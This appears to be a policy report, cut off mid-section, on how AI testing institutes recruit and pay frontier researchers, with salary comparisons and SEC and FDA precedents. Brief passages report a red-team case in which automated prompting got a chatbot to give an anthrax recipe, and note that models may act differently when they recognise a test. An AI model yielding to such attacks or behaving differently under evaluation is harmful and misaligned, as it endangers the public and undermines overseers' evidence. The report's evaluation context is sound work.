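# Recruiting and keeping frontier AI researchers in public scrutiny bodies

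## What a public scrutiny body does and whom it needs to hire

A public scrutiny body checks claims, systems or advice that others have produced, and reports what it finds. Governments and parliaments have long relied on such bodies in public finance and audit. Since 2023 a number of governments have added bodies that check advanced AI, and these share a staffing problem. Most of the scientists and engineers able to build, test or probe the most capable current models (frontier researchers) work for the models' developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which pay them more than a government will. A public body that wants their knowledge has to hire or borrow them from the firms it checks.

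Budget offices are a familiar example of public scrutiny bodies. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost, and the UK Office for Budget Responsibility checks the Treasury's costings of tax and spending measures at each Budget. Neither office decides policy, but both are useful because their staff can redo the calculations and publish results that ministers or legislators may dislike.

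An institute that tests AI models does comparable work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four experts in London who asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The institute shares such results with the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

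### Checking policy advice from an AI model

Verifying policy advice from an AI model would involve both kinds of work. In an invented example, a finance ministry asks a model how much revenue it would raise by lifting the tax on capital gains from 20% to 25%. Taxpayers report £60 billion of gains a year, so the present rate brings in £12 billion. If nobody changed their behaviour, the new rate would bring in £15 billion, which is £3 billion more.

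People can put off selling their assets, though, and the estimate depends on how many do. Economists express this as an elasticity, here the percentage fall in reported gains for each 1% rise in the tax rate. Raising the rate from 20% to 25% is a 25% rise. With an elasticity of 0.2, reported gains fall by 5% to £57 billion, and the tax brings in £2.25 billion more than before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the extra revenue is only about £1.1 billion. At 1.0, gains fall to £45 billion and the ministry loses £750 million a year. Suppose the model's output is an estimate of £2.25 billion and a recommendation to raise the rate. Someone then has to check the data, the reliability of the model and the reasoning behind the recommendation.

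| Check | Questions about the tax estimate | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Is £60 billion a normal year, or did people sell early to beat an expected tax rise? Does the figure match the tax authority's records? | Tax statistics, knowledge of government records, data engineering |
| Reliability of the model | Does the answer survive a rewording of the question, or a hint about the number the minister wants? How accurate is the model on tax changes whose results came after its training? | Design of experiments, statistics, software for running tests at scale, adversarial testing, knowledge of how training shapes a model's answers |
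| Reasoning | Which study supports an elasticity of 0.2, and does it apply to this tax? Does the written explanation match the calculation that the model ran? Does the recommendation follow from the estimate? | Public economics, policy judgement, the ability to read a model's code and working |

A good budget office already employs people who can do the first check and most of the third, but it would struggle with the second. An economist can redo a single estimate by hand, but when a ministry receives hundreds of them, the checker needs to know how often the model goes wrong and on what sort of question. Suppose the checker runs the same tax question 50 times, and 40 runs use an elasticity near 0.2 while 10 use one near 1.0 and find that the tax loses money. A ministry that asked the question once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting the

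second answer.

Running the question 50 times is easy, but a model's performance depends heavily on the tools and instructions that surround it, so testers have to experiment with different set-ups before they know what it can do. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, adds that evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, brute-forced it, or failed because the question itself was faulty. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which the British institute is studying. If so, a good record on rehearsed tax questions would be weaker evidence about live advice than it seems. A scrutiny body needs frontier researchers, or people close to that standard, to do this work.

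Today's AI institutes mainly test models and do not verify policy advice, so their experience applies to a public scrutiny body only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for recruitment, because a body that checked AI-written tax estimates would compete with the same employers for many of the same testers. It is weaker for economists and statisticians, for whom fiscal offices are a better precedent.

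### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

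The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory power. Many developers voluntarily let it test their models before release (Kahn, 2026, *A troubling rogue AI incident*), and they often publish its findings alongside the model. Accounts differ on how much else it sees. The Star reported that its researchers receive no information about how developers train their leading models, whereas AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Each developer decides how much access to give, and this may well vary from firm to firm.

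The published figures for its size also conflict. In May 2026 The Star reported "roughly 100 employees", while a copy of the institute's own description saved in June lists "100+ technical staff" and separate policy, operations and strategy teams. The institute's figure is safer because it comes from the employer and specifies which staff it covers. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the newspaper's number left out the other teams. The whole institute therefore employs more than 100 people, but how many more is a guess. When the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of a larger American centre, it assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, a ratio it described as in line with AISI's. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would need 10 to 17 support staff, not counting any policy team.

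AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The Star's figure of £360 million in government backing is about five and a half times as large, so it makes sense only as a total over several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards. That would add £40 million a year to the budget if spread over three years, or £24 million a year over five.

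### The US center

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its mandate towards national security and foreign models, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is consistent with an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), directs the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

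Its work rests on voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified tests for national security dangers, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. It is less clear whether the public will see the results. In June 2026, Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials also told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A body in that position can still test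 models, but it does only part of a scrutiny body's job.

The center's own appropriation is at most $10 million a year. The $55 million also cited as its budget is for a wider programme. The wording from Congress, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for all of NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" for the center. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, describes the same split.

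The center had a little more to spend in the 2026 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Comparisons with Britain disagree because only some include the loan. AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate The Star used. ABC News puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times the American funding, which matches $88 million divided by $15 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, the White House has requested $27 million. The Institute for Progress, which campaigns for a bigger center and signed the letter to Congress, estimates that the work the administration has assigned it would cost $84 million a year.

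Headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American center. If AISI employs between 100 and 150 people, the center has fewer than 50, and possibly not many more than 30.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office is the only one of the three with legal power over developers. The European Commission established it by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and the EU's AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that it has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes and underlie chatbots. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only support companies, receive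 information and hold technical discussions with them. Its formal powers to investigate and enforce took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). From then on, developers must answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the firmest staff figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who doubted that the Office had the technical capacity for its job. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The trade outlet Forkast put the total at roughly 165 in August 2026, which is plausible for a growing office but not officially confirmed. Because the Office sits inside the Commission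 and has no separate grant like AISI's, its headcount is a better guide to its size than any single budget figure.

The total overstates the Office's capacity to supervise general-purpose models, since it includes people who do other work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people on the supervision of general-purpose models alone by 2030. The safety unit, which has about 40 people, is a closer comparison with that target. It is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff, so the Office has far fewer specialists than AISI, even though it has the strongest powers over developers and AISI depends on their goodwill.

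### From concentration to competence

More money would help the US center, but it would not by itself supply the experts it needs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told a House hearing that the center could use more resources. He also said, according to FedScoop, that the experts it needs for testing are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

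Developers employ most frontier researchers, and competition leads them to keep much of what those researchers learn secret, so a public body cannot acquire the knowledge just by reading published papers. This concentration also pushes up pay. A body that cannot match the pay has to recruit quickly when a suitable person is available and offer something other than money. Some recruits will see the job as a few years of public service, after which they may go to a developer, and short tenures mean that the body must keep recruiting from the same small pool. That creates conflicts of interest, because a tester who has come from one of the firms under examination, or hopes to work for one, may have a stake in the result. Strict rules against such conflicts can put off the candidates the body most needs. All of these problems affect the body's competence, which in the tax example means having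 someone on the public payroll who would notice that the elasticity was wrong.

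## Where AI experts work and how large the pay gap is

Statistics on where AI experts work count people who finish a doctorate in AI or publish papers about it, many of whom have never worked on a leading model. The figures are therefore better evidence of where the field is heading than of how many suitable people a public body could hire.

### First jobs after a doctorate

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 62.75% (288) of the people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went into industry, 31.59% (145) into academia and 1.96% (9) into government. A few others were self-employed, unemployed or in jobs outside these sectors. Excluding them raises industry's share to 65%, a figure the report also uses.

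Nine people is very few for every kind of government job in two countries, and AISI alone has more than ten times as many technical staff. The survey does not show whether graduates turned down government jobs or government had few to offer.

Industry's lead has narrowed recently. In 2022 companies hired 280 new doctorates, or 77% of those entering the three sectors. In 2024 they hired almost the same number, while academia's intake had risen from 79 to 145. The report's highlights describe industry's share as flat, but it was the number that stayed level. Stanford HAI says the change challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. That may be too hopeful, since the data cover only first jobs, and a new academic can leave a year later. In computing as a whole, industry's share rose slightly, from 60.4% of US doctorates with known jobs in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing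 Research Association (CRA), which runs the survey.

### Moves from universities to companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to US Census employment data to track the careers of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The paper counts any employer outside the universities as industry, including hospitals as well as technology firms, so these figures overstate the share working for AI developers.

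The share of academic AI researchers who leave for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the following five years. After 2017, researchers under 40 moved more often to large, long-established firms, while their moves to other firms stayed level. That year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which gave an advantage to companies with large amounts of data and computing power.

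Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar drift among 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. The share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after their degree fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, while the share at six big technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. The six do not include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that matter most to a scrutiny body today.

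Their study also helps to explain how companies find these people. A leading AI conference publishes both accepted and rejected papers, with the referees' scores, so Miserocchi and colleagues could compare accepted and rejected authors whose papers had similar scores. Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. A public body that looks for talent in conference proceedings is choosing from the same people as the developers, who approach them early in their careers.

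Companies also draw disproportionately on the strongest academics. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an article in the journal AI & Society, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, researchers about five years into their careers with top-ranking citations were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than those ten years in with average citations.

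Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, the hundredfold difference means that the veterans' chance of leaving in a given year was at most 1%. The comparison is also between an exceptional group and an ordinary one, so it is weak evidence about the many researchers in between. Still, it suggests that the averages above understate concentration at the top of the field, where a scrutiny body most needs to recruit.

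AI researchers publish less after they move to industry. Three years after the move, those in the Census data published about 65% fewer papers a year than colleagues who had moved between universities, and they took out far more patents. Miserocchi and colleagues found a 57% fall in publications after five years, compared with people who took tenure-track posts. The similar results are more convincing because the two teams used different data and comparison groups.

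### What public bodies pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has five pay levels for technical staff, and most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary combines a civil service base with a technical talent allowance. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers to work on controlling future AI agents, gives the full scale. The last column below applies the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of the base.

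| Level | Base | Allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says that staff receive the allowance in their normal pay and can spend it as they like. The allowance lets AISI pay a Level 7 researcher almost twice the civil service base. However, AISI's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. If it applied to the whole £145,000, it would be about £42,000 a year, roughly double what AISI pays. Promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 doesn't increase the contribution, because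 the base is the same.

The AI Security Institute was willing to consider paying more than £145,000 for someone to lead one of its technical teams. Its advert for the post, *Research Director* (2025), gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual range for senior technical staff.

The US center has less flexibility on pay. NIST's February advert, *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), offered $121,785 to $197,200. That is £91,000 to £148,000 at the exchange rate used in the earlier budget comparison, about $1.33 to the pound, so the British and American scales have nearly the same maximum. The post spans two NIST pay bands, ZP-IV and ZP-V. According to CAISI's advert for a technical post, published under the center's earlier name, the higher band calls for experience leading technical teams and projects.

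The $197,200 is almost certainly a legal ceiling. It equals the 2026 rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay table for senior federal appointees. Federal rules cap salaries, including local supplements, at that rate for most white-collar staff. A manager at the center could not offer a candidate a $250,000 salary, even with money from elsewhere in the budget.

The EU AI Office recruits many of its specialists as contract agents, who work for the Commission on fixed terms. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 such posts in 2027, if the budget allows. The posts include roles for lawyers and operations staff as well as technologists. Technology specialists enter function group IV, the highest group for contract agents, which covers grades 13 to 18. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend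 it to six years in total.

The call lists grades but no salaries, and tax differences make pay hard to compare with London or Washington. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, but the EU deducts its own tax at rates that rise from 8% to 45%. Take-home pay is therefore a better basis for comparing a job in Brussels with one elsewhere, since gross pay can make the Brussels job look better or worse paid than it is.

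### What developers pay

Anthropic's London adverts are the most direct comparison because AISI recruits in the same city. The *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* role is advertised at £260,000 to £630,000 a year for research into how computing power turns into model capability. The engineer would design experiments, run small research projects and improve the systems that train models. The role requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and a doctorate is optional.

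Anthropic offers the same salary range for a more operational job, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*. The engineer helps to keep large training runs going, works in the office five days a week and may have to deal with faults on evenings and weekends during a launch. In January 2026 the advertised range was £250,000 to £435,000. It has since risen to £260,000 to £630,000, a 45% increase at the top, so any comparison with the top figure quickly goes out of date.

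The January advert promised equity (shares in the company, or rights to them) and possibly incentive pay, in addition to base salary. None of the adverts gives a value for the shares, which would depend on the size of the grant and the share price when the employee receives them. Shares also create a conflict of interest if their owner later joins a scrutiny body.

American employment records give some idea of high earners' total pay because they include shares once employees own them outright and options once employees use them. Using these records, Akcigit and colleagues found that the pay threshold for the top 1% of researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The academic threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The data stop before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they don't capture how competition since then has affected pay.

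Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, can outbid governments for staff because they aren't bound by a civil service scale or a federal pay cap. Developers can outbid the nonprofits, which depend on funders and have no company shares to offer. Public bodies compete with these nonprofits for testers but may also recruit from them.

### Two years at AISI or Anthropic

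A researcher in London would earn £145,000 a year at the top of AISI's ordinary scale, or £630,000 at the top of Anthropic's advertised range. Choosing AISI would therefore mean giving up £485,000 in salary each year, or £970,000 over two years.

Tax reduces that figure by almost half. Both salaries are above £125,140, where the top rate of British income tax begins, so the researcher would pay 45% income tax and 2% National Insurance on the whole difference. At the rates for the 2026–27 tax year, and before the employee's own pension contributions, take-home pay is about £88,600 at AISI and £345,700 at Anthropic. That leaves a gap of £257,000 a year, or £514,000 over two years.

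AISI's employer pension contributions total £43,226 over two years, which narrows the gap further, to about £471,000. This figure is rough because the researcher will pay tax on the pension when drawing it, and Anthropic will also contribute to a pension.

Equity would widen the gap. Suppose Anthropic also gave the researcher shares worth £200,000 a year. The researcher would keep about £106,000 of that after tax, or £212,000 over two years, bringing the total gap to about £683,000. Without equity, the gap would still be nearly £500,000 in take-home pay and pension contributions.

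### Why the top figures mislead

Few people face that choice. Employers reserve the top of a salary range for the strongest candidate they can imagine hiring, and Anthropic's range is wide enough to cover people at very different stages of their careers. The work also differs, so someone who is excellent at designing tests for dangerous capabilities may never have run a training cluster with thousands of processors, and would not be offered £630,000 to do it.

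Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* explains pay at the top by comparing the best researchers with star musicians and sprinters. A small advantage in quality is worth a great deal when it reaches a huge market and an employer cannot replace it by hiring more people. Suppose a developer spends £5 billion a year running its models, and one researcher finds a way to cut that by 2%, saving £100 million a year. If ten weaker researchers would never have found it, the developer can rationally pay that one person far more than the other ten combined. This reasoning helps explain why Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years, as Schneier and Sanders mention in their essay. It has little bearing on what an experienced tester could earn.

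The Census data also show a wider pay gap among the highest earners. In 2021, the threshold for the top 1% was almost five times as high in industry as in academia. Average earnings were much closer. From 2011 to 2021, men doing AI research averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, a ratio of 1.7, and the ratio for women was 1.5. Among researchers who changed jobs, those who left for industry earned 63% more than those who moved to another university.

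A fairer comparison would match people by seniority and type of work. In January 2026, Anthropic was offering £250,000 to £270,000 for a London research job and welcomed applicants who had published on machine learning or AI safety. The job is closer to AISI's work than pretraining is, and is a reasonable match for a mid-level AISI researcher. Anthropic also offered £270,000 to £340,000 for a London job in post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. It preferred senior engineers for that job, so the natural comparison is with AISI's usual pay range for senior technical staff.

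| Comparison | AISI salary | Anthropic salary | Gap between midpoints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-level researcher (AISI Level 4) | £85,000–£95,000 | £250,000–£270,000 | £170,000 | 2.9 |
| Senior researcher (AISI Levels 5–7) | £105,000–£145,000 | £270,000–£340,000 | £180,000 | 2.4 |
| Top of both scales | £145,000 | £630,000 | £485,000 | 4.3 |

For the senior researcher, the gap after tax is about £95,000 a year, or £191,000 over two years. That is well under half of the £514,000 in the comparison of maxima, though equity would widen the gap. The matches between grades are judgements, because neither employer publishes a guide to how its levels correspond to the other's. Offers from both employers to the same person would be much better evidence. Some AISI researchers might enter Anthropic at a lower grade than their experience suggests, and others might not get an offer.

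The gap is still large when roles are matched by seniority. The lowest salary in any of these Anthropic adverts, £250,000, is £105,000 above the top of AISI's ordinary scale. A modest rise in public pay would leave the two ranges far apart, even if it helped recruitment.

A public body is in a stronger position when it competes with universities. AI researchers in American academia earned an average of $87,000 in 2021, not adjusted for inflation, according to Akcigit and colleagues. The US center's lowest advertised salary in 2026 was 40% higher than that, although doctoral students and part-time teachers lower the academic average and pay has probably risen since 2021. A postdoctoral researcher with no offer from a developer could well earn more in government.

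## What happens when public bodies pay more

A public body that wants to pay a specialist more than its standard scale allows needs both permission and money. It can add an allowance or persuade the legislature to authorise a separate scale, but somebody still has to fund the higher pay. It can raise money by charging the industry it supervises, but if it is still tied to the standard scale, it can spend that money only on more people at the same pay.

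### Allowances, separate scales and industry fees

An allowance, such as AISI's technical talent allowance, is the quickest option because grades and base salaries stay as they are. A British department normally needs the Treasury's agreement to exceed the government's pay limits, but not an act of Parliament. If the average allowance is £50,000, paying it to 100 technical staff costs £5 million a year, less than 8% of AISI's £66 million budget.

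Ministers can end an allowance as easily as they approved it. It can also lose its value without anyone deciding to cut it, as happened at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets. According to *Pay Parity Implementation*, a plan the SEC sent to Congress in 2002, the federal personnel agency had allowed the SEC since 1992 to pay experienced attorneys and accountants about 10% above base. In 1994 the government introduced annual pay rises tied to location. Staff on the special rates could not receive them, so their advantage began to disappear. The SEC also gave some employees retention allowances of 5% to 20% of base pay, but twenty of the recipients left within three years.

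A separate pay scale set by statute is harder to win and harder to withdraw, since withdrawing it takes another act of the legislature. When Congress considered one for the SEC, the chairman of the House Government Reform Committee, Dan Burton, objected to exempting the agency from civil service pay rules, as PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, reported. Congress passed the law, but the White House left the money for it out of the next budget request. The SEC had asked for $76 million, or about $25,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 employees. The administration offered to let the agency start with about $25 million in surplus fees from earlier years.

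A public body that collects fees from industry avoids this annual argument only if it controls the money. The SEC expected to collect $1.33 billion in fees in fiscal year 2003, nearly twice what Congress allowed it to spend. American bank regulators, by contrast, operate outside the regular appropriations process.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, depends on fees that Congress must periodically renew. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains that each law covering fees for medical products generally lasts five years. It sets the first year's total and a formula for adjusting it later. In return for the fees, the FDA does not promise approval but agrees to deadlines and other performance targets, such as ten months for a standard review of a new drug and six for a priority one, according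 to AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs is in extreme jeopardy*.

The FDA can also lose industry fees when the government cuts its own contribution, because the fee programme depends on minimum levels of government funding. Fierce Pharma's *FDA staff cuts could disrupt drug reviews, putting agency's critical funding programs at risk* described how layoffs could push the agency below those levels.

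Far fewer companies would pay an AI levy. If three developers shared AISI's whole budget equally, each would pay £22 million a year, and losing one would cut the institute's income by a third. Payment would have to be compulsory, or a developer that disliked a test result could stop paying. FDA-style negotiations would still give developers a say in how quickly the institute had to finish its tests.

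### The Securities and Exchange Commission

Bank regulators gained the power to pay above the federal scale during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and the SEC competed with them for staff. In 2002 the SEC could pay a second-year attorney at most $72,000, while a comparable attorney at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation could earn $97,800. Private employers were offering departing senior attorneys between $185,000 and $250,000. The SEC's pay reform was meant to close the gap with the bank regulators but leave most of the gap with law firms. The SEC told Congress that it could never, and should not, match private salaries.

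The new pay scale took effect in May 2002. Staff turnover fell, but most of the evidence comes from a period when much else was changing. The figures below combine the SEC's own records with those in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (Hillman, 2003), testimony for what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Fiscal year | Annual turnover | Changes that year |
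|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Attorneys 17.5%, accountants 13.8%, examiners 13.9% | None to pay |
| 2001 | 9% across the three groups | Special pay rates returned in March |
| 2002 | 6% | New pay scale from May |
| 2003, to July | About 4% | Budget rose 45% in February |

Turnover fell most before the reform. Among all permanent SEC staff, it dropped from 13.8% in 2000 to 8.5% in 2001, while the rate across the federal government fell only from 6.8% to 6.4%. The special rates may explain some of the SEC's drop. The end of the technology boom may also explain some of it, because it would have reduced private demand for securities lawyers much more than for most other federal employees.

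The further fall to 4% is more encouraging, though Hillman warned that it could also reflect the job market. The figure may also slightly understate annual turnover, which would be just over 5% if 4% was the share of staff who left in the first nine months of the fiscal year. Pay was not the only reason to stay, since the SEC had agreed with its new union on flexible hours, home working and help with tuition fees.

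Vacancies at the SEC rose despite higher pay, from 280 in September 2001 to 782 two years later, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004). Congress had funded 842 new posts in the meantime, so the rise doesn't mean that higher pay failed. By March 2004 vacancies had fallen to 454, helped by a 2003 law that exempted some jobs from open competition. Regional offices had filled 210 of their 294 vacancies, but the division that reviews company accounts had filled only 56 of 193, which managers blamed on competition for accountants.

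Part of that competition came from the government's own response to the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the SEC more work and more money, but it also required companies to improve their financial reporting and created a new audit board, and both the companies and the board wanted accountants. The SEC ended the 2003 fiscal year with $120 million unspent, partly because the money had arrived late and partly because the agency couldn't hire fast enough. Laws requiring AI developers to test their models could similarly raise developers' demand for testers just as a public body received the money to recruit them.

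Staff noticed the higher pay. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) repeated questions GAO had asked attorneys, accountants and examiners in 2001. Of the 531 staff sampled, 388 gave usable replies. Satisfaction with pay and flexible working had risen significantly, but staff were less happy with their immediate supervisors, communication from management and how the agency appraised their work. The survey left out anyone hired in the previous three years and anyone who had left. It therefore shows how the reform affected people who stayed, but provides little evidence of whether the reform attracted better recruits.

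The SEC kept its pay scale but still lost many staff when the government wanted fewer employees. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) reports that 871 people, about 18% of the workforce, left in the 2025 fiscal year. Almost 600 took early retirement, a payment to leave, or the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. The other 272 were about 5.5% of staff, far below the turnover of 2000. Some who took the incentives would probably have left anyway, so the underlying rate was somewhat higher than 5.5%. Of the 61 employees GAO interviewed, 33 said departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them.

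### The Food and Drug Administration

The FDA paid less than the companies it regulates, which makes it a closer precedent for AI. Before the reform, its drug review division had more than 700 vacancies, and the division's director, Janet Woodcock, said that drug companies could pay "roughly twice as much as we can", according to the news site LAist. The FDA (2018) told Congress that its average pay was more than 20% below the private sector's in some critical occupations. Some managers earned less than the people they supervised.

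The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 let the FDA design its own pay system for scientific, technical and professional staff who work on medical products, and appoint them without the usual public advertisement. The highest salary is $400,000. An internal board approves salaries in the upper half of most senior bands, and its commissioner must approve any in the top band. In the Washington area in 2021, the maximum salary for staff below executive level was $235,553, compared with $172,500 on the ordinary scale.

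The FDA was slow to use these powers. It made its first appointments under them in February 2018, and by September 2020 it had only 379 employees on the new scale. A year later it had 1,150, or about 6% of its workforce, according to GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022). An earlier FDA analysis found that most employees on the new scale were existing staff who had moved from other pay systems. Another part of the Cures Act allowed the health department to employ up to 2,000 senior scientists and pay them up to $400,000. The department hadn't used this authority at all, according to Mezher's *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* (2020).

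The FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products limited how many people it put on the higher pay scale because it has a relatively small budget and would have to keep paying them for years. Paperwork also held numbers down, since managers had to justify each person as outstanding. These are fairly ordinary problems, but a body that took almost five years to put 6% of its staff on a better scale would struggle to keep up with frontier AI.

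Higher pay for some also caused resentment and competition inside the agency. Staff who worked only on food or tobacco were ineligible, however scarce their skills. Officials told GAO that pay gaps were emerging between centers that used the powers heavily and those that used them less or were ineligible, as Government Executive (2022) reported. An AI institute could have the same trouble if it paid machine learning researchers far more than economists. In the tax example, the economist who checks the elasticity is as necessary as the person who tests the model. The institute could make this fairer by tying higher pay to published evidence of outside salaries for each occupation, so that an economist who is equally hard to recruit can receive it too, although that would make the policy more expensive.

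It is hard to tell whether the reform improved retention. FDA officials said retention had improved since 2018 but acknowledged that the pandemic and the agency's generous home-working policy may have contributed. GAO criticised the FDA for having no measure that could separate the effect of the new powers from that of other factors. It suggested, for example, comparing hiring times under each set of rules. The new salaries also remained below market rates. For one type of supervisory lawyer, the middle of the pay band was 10% below the estimated private-sector median, and the gaps were wider in the senior bands.

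The FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research* hiring tables show that the drug center grew from 5,482 employees to 6,044 over the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. It lost 355 people in the first year and 287 in the second, or 6.5% and 5.0% of the staff it had at the start of each year. It is unclear how much higher pay contributed, because there is no matching series from before 2018 and industry fees were also growing. GAO's *FDA* (2026) found that difficulties in recruiting, training and keeping staff persisted until the 2025 reorganisation and weakened the agency's oversight.

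Only some departures have much to do with pay. An FDA official said that 634 people left the agency in the 2023 fiscal year, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Of these, 239 retired and 184 went to the private sector. Even if higher salaries had kept all 184, more than two-thirds of those who left would still have gone.

The next large change came from government cuts to the federal workforce, not from private employers. During the 2025 fiscal year, the drug center lost 1,219 people, about a fifth of its staff, and hired 126. The FDA as a whole had shrunk by 4,550 employees by April 2026. According to a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, the agency wanted 3,200 more reviewers and investigators but had hired only 350 by May, and it admitted using industry fees for severance and leave payments to staff it had dismissed.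 Scientists considering an offer from the agency now have to weigh job security as well as salary.

### Whether money attracts the wrong people

A common objection to higher public pay is that it attracts people who care more about money than about the work. The records of the SEC and FDA can't show whether this is true, because neither agency offered different salaries to comparable groups of candidates. Two field experiments provide better evidence.

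In 2011 the Mexican government was recruiting 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities. For *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise the job at either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. More than 2,000 applicants took tests of reasoning and personality and answered questions about their motivation to serve the public. The researchers then randomised the job offers, which let them study who accepted a job as well as who applied.

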